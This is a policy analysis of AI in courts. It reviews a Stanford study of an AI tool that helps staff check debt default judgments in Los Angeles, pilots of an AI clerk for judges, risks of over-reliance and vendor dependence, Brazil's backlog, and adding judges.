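### The Los Angeles debt review tool

Courts miss these errors partly because they lack time. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. The court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages. These figures come from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Stanford team that worked with the court.

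The team audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers. It concluded that the court should have refused 4 percent outright, for example because the debt buyer had sued too late, and should have awarded less money in another 10 percent. It also found that 32 percent contained errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before getting a judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the team examined, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

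The researchers then built an AI tool, the Default Assistant, to help staff find such errors. It converts the scanned complaint, the request for judgment and the company's sworn evidence into text. For each requirement, it finds the most relevant pages and uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to pick out quotations and tables. Ordinary software discards any passage that doesn't appear in the file. The model then marks the requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, with links to the passages. A person reads the recommendation and makes the decision.

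To test the tool, the researchers trained 66 law students to review debt cases and randomly gave half of the review group access to it. Each student had up to ten minutes per case.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Cases with a disqualifying defect that students rejected | 73% | 82% |
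| Cases without such a defect that students wrongly rejected | 18% | 9% |
| Requests for too much money that students caught | 61% | 94% |

The third row is based on only 11 reviews, so the improvement is one more case. The evidence for fewer wrongful rejections is much stronger.

The Pew Charitable Trusts describe the benefit as 53 percent fewer errors and 33 percent less time. Those figures come from an earlier version of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) and are the largest statistically significant improvements on any single requirement. The average time saving was 26 percent in both versions. Pew's error figure is less misleading than it looks, because the share of wrong answers in the newer version fell by nearly half, from about 12 to 6 percent.

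The tool may not save the court much time. Checking seven requirements at 37 seconds each takes about 4.3 minutes, slightly more than the attorneys spend now. But attorneys who used it could check each case more thoroughly in roughly the same time.

The study leaves open whether experienced attorneys would gain less than students, and whether they would stop checking the recommendations after a few hundred cases. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of three law students, who sometimes disagreed. They are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

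Even perfect review would leave some debtors unprotected. None of the seven requirements covers whether the defendant received the lawsuit, and a company can often correct a minor error and still win. The study didn't measure whether better review leads to smaller judgments or fewer garnished paychecks.

### Help for tenants and other defendants

A person who answers a lawsuit can point out errors that no document check would find, so Los Angeles is also testing ways to get more tenants to respond. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a man who stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed, then missed the deadline to answer his landlord's suit because the deadline was buried in fine print. Court clerks often can't help much in such cases because the law forbids them to give legal advice.

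The court and Stanford have redesigned the notice the court sends to tenants, using simpler language and highlighting the deadline. A randomized trial is testing a combination of paper notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. According to Stanford University, the team will also test the Default Assistant and an AI tool that asks people about their situation and refers them to legal help. The team and two organizations, including the American Arbitration Association, plan an online system for settling disputes.

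These projects have not yet published results. More answers would help tenants but also give judges more work. If the share of tenants who answer rose from 45 to 60 percent, the number of contested cases would grow by a third. A settlement system could resolve some of these cases, though a tenant without a lawyer might accept a poor offer there, as she might in a courthouse hallway.

Courts could also make it easier to answer a lawsuit. The Pew Charitable Trusts suggest dropping the fee and the requirement for a formal written answer, so that a defendant could simply appear and explain. They also suggest requiring location data to prove that someone delivered the papers, which could help people who would otherwise never receive them.

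### AI tools for judges

In February 2026 the Los Angeles court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand. It combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and can research the law, summarize motions and draft tentative rulings. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the contract is worth about $314,000 and that six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool in civil cases. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement and uses the tool mainly for research memos.

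The Los Angeles contract also allows the court to use the tool on some important criminal motions, including requests to exclude evidence and challenges to convictions. The court says it has not begun using the tool for these motions and may be years from using such a tool in regular work. It also says it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided, though the contract permits tests on live cases.

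How many judges already use AI is uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports a law professor's statement that more than 60 percent of federal judges have used it in their work at least once. That use could range from checking a definition to drafting an opinion. In a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County, only 10 to 12 percent responded, or about 15 people. Several who had tried AI stopped using it because it produced inaccurate information.

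#### Arbel's argument for adopting AI

Arbel argues that courts should adopt AI before a surge in filings forces them into worse ways of coping. When caseloads grow, judges tend to adjust what he calls "legal thermostats," such as fees, standards of proof and the facts a complaint must contain. These changes apply to good and bad claims alike. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court made it harder for workers to prove that an employer had retaliated against them, partly because it feared that an easier test would encourage frivolous claims.

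Arbel also expects AI to weaken some of these filters. Requiring a detailed complaint used to discourage people who didn't think their case was worth the effort, but a chatbot can now supply the detail.

Arbel would start with modest uses, such as labeling exhibits, summarizing filings and answering a judge's questions about a long document. He compared the models of the time to a "diligent, and earnest attorney of middling ability," whose work a judge would have to verify. Today's models are much better, but a judge still has to check any fact that could decide the case.

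AI summaries of court filings could reduce the advantage of the side that writes more, much as a page limit does. If a landlord files 83 pages and a tenant files 17, a judge who reads a two-page summary of each side's argument is less likely to be worn down by the length of the landlord's filing. But a well-funded party could test drafts on similar software until the summary came out in its favor.

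Arbel discusses a deeper objection from the law professor Richard Re, that writing an opinion is part of how a judge decides. Writing out an argument that seemed sound can expose a flaw, which a judge who edits an AI draft may never discover. Arbel replies that this concern hardly applies to finding a document or fixing a typing error. That is persuasive for those uses, but Learned Hand's tentative rulings are much closer to what worries Re.

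### Over-reliance, hidden errors and dependence on vendors

The Los Angeles debt study provides some direct evidence on over-reliance. Students caught most of the Default Assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some that students working alone did not make. The harm from these mistakes was smaller than the benefit from correct recommendations. Links to the evidence probably helped, since Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations without evidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

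A draft ruling is harder to check than a payment date. A Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously to CalMatters, feared that courts would start from the tool's draft and "get stuck to that initial analysis." Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published the results as of May 2026.

Errors can also spread further when a whole court uses one tool. *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026), a California judge's argument for shared review tools, acknowledges this risk. Suppose software misreads the date format on one debt buyer's statements and approves 600 claims that are too old. Thirty busy attorneys reviewing the same claims would probably make different mistakes, and some would notice the problem. A company that files thousands of cases could also learn which documents the tool approves and adjust its template.

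Schwartz still prefers a common tool to letting each judge experiment with a chatbot, because the quality of review would otherwise depend on the judge's skill with AI. Lawyers could run the same checks before filing, which would save the court from reading a defective request two or three times. To limit the risk of repeated errors, courts could have people review a random sample of approved cases without seeing the AI's answers.

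People can't easily challenge an AI error if they don't know the court used AI. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts' policies require disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document, according to CalMatters, so a judge could lightly edit an AI-drafted ruling and not have to disclose it. Disclosure is more useful for rulings than for parties' briefs, because the losing side would know to check the court's reasoning before the deadline to appeal.

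Saxena reports that in March a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. This shows that the judge remains responsible, but the court could act only after someone found the mistake.

Most courts would have to buy these tools. Stanford HAI notes that courts have limited technical capacity and that the country has 14,000 local court jurisdictions without standardized systems, which makes it hard to build one product for all of them. A small court may therefore depend on the seller to tell it how well the product works and how much the court needs it.

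Companies that sell AI tools to courts have a financial interest in how much courts think filings have grown. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of one such company, Learned Hand, told a conference that federal court filings had grown 346 percent since 2004. Federal civil cases grew by about 42 percent between September 2005 and June 2026. Klapper may have been counting something else, such as documents, but a court that relied on his figure could greatly overestimate the growth in its caseload.

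In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose that the judiciary run its own secure environment for testing the most advanced models. A court could then give several models the same 100 decided motions and compare their mistakes before signing a contract. The National Center for State Courts already has a practice environment for judges. A shared environment with published error rates would help small courts most, because they can't afford to run their own tests.

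Public trust may depend on what the AI does as well as how accurate it is. Arbel cites experiments in which people regarded human judges as fairer than AI judges. Those experiments concerned AI that decides cases, so they are weaker evidence of how people would view software that finds a missing document. But if courts keep their use of AI secret, people could confuse the two uses. For example, a tenant who learns after losing that a judge used AI may assume that it decided her case.

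### Brazil's experience

Brazil shows how hard it is to reduce a backlog even when courts become more productive. Its courts had about 80 million open cases at the end of 2024, or more than 4,000 per judge. They adopted AI early. In 2018 the Supreme Federal Court introduced Victor, a system that sorts appeals by legal issue. By 2023 the National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the judiciary, had counted about 140 AI projects.

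Brazilian courts closed roughly 35 million cases in 2019 and 45 million in 2024. But new cases rose from about 30 million to 39 million a year, which offset most of that increase. The backlog was no smaller in 2024 than in 2019.

This fits, but doesn't prove, Priest's argument that faster courts attract more cases. Electronic filing and small claims courts that charge no initial fee also make it easy to sue in Brazil. AI doesn't account for all the extra closures either. In 2024, a new rule let judges close small tax collection suits that had stalled, which removed millions of old cases. Comparing courts that adopted similar tools at different times would show whether filings rose faster where judges had more help.

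Brazil has also tried to control abusive mass litigation. In October 2024 the council advised judges to look for signs of abuse, such as nearly identical complaints or one dispute split into many suits. In March 2025 the Superior Court of Justice held that a judge who sees such signs can ask the plaintiff for evidence that the claim is genuine. This resembles a proof-of-debt law, but the burden often falls on an individual suing a bank. A plaintiff with a real claim may lose because she can't produce a document that only the bank has.

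### Adding judges and court staff

More judges would add capacity without the risk of AI errors. The 69 district judgeships that the Judicial Conference requested in 2025 would increase the total by about 10 percent. AI could in theory add a similar amount of capacity. If a federal judge spent a third of their working time checking documents, and a tool cut that time by 26 percent, the judge could handle about 9 percent more cases. Nobody has measured such a saving for federal judges, and the example assumes they would use the saved time for more cases.

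New judges can also do work that software can't, such as questioning a witness or persuading angry parties to settle. When Israel added registrars, its judges used the time this freed to hear more witnesses. But Congress rarely creates judgeships, while a court can sign a software contract in months.

Arbel doubts that money alone would let courts handle a large surge in litigation. The federal courts had a budget of about $9.4 billion, and civil legal aid received about $2.7 billion. Moving all legal aid funding to the courts would raise their budget by less than 30 percent, but Arbel thinks litigation could double. The move would also take lawyers away from the people who most need them.

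His point is weaker for routine work that doesn't require a judge. At four minutes each, Los Angeles's 30,000 default requests take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time attorney's work. The Stanford team's trained students took about 14 minutes per case when they audited the files. Spending that long on every request would take about 5,000 more hours, or two and a half more attorneys. If each attorney cost $200,000 a year, the court would need $500,000, which it could raise by charging debt buyers about $17 per request. If the Default Assistant cut the time for this fuller review by a quarter, the court would need about one and a half more attorneys instead of two and a half.
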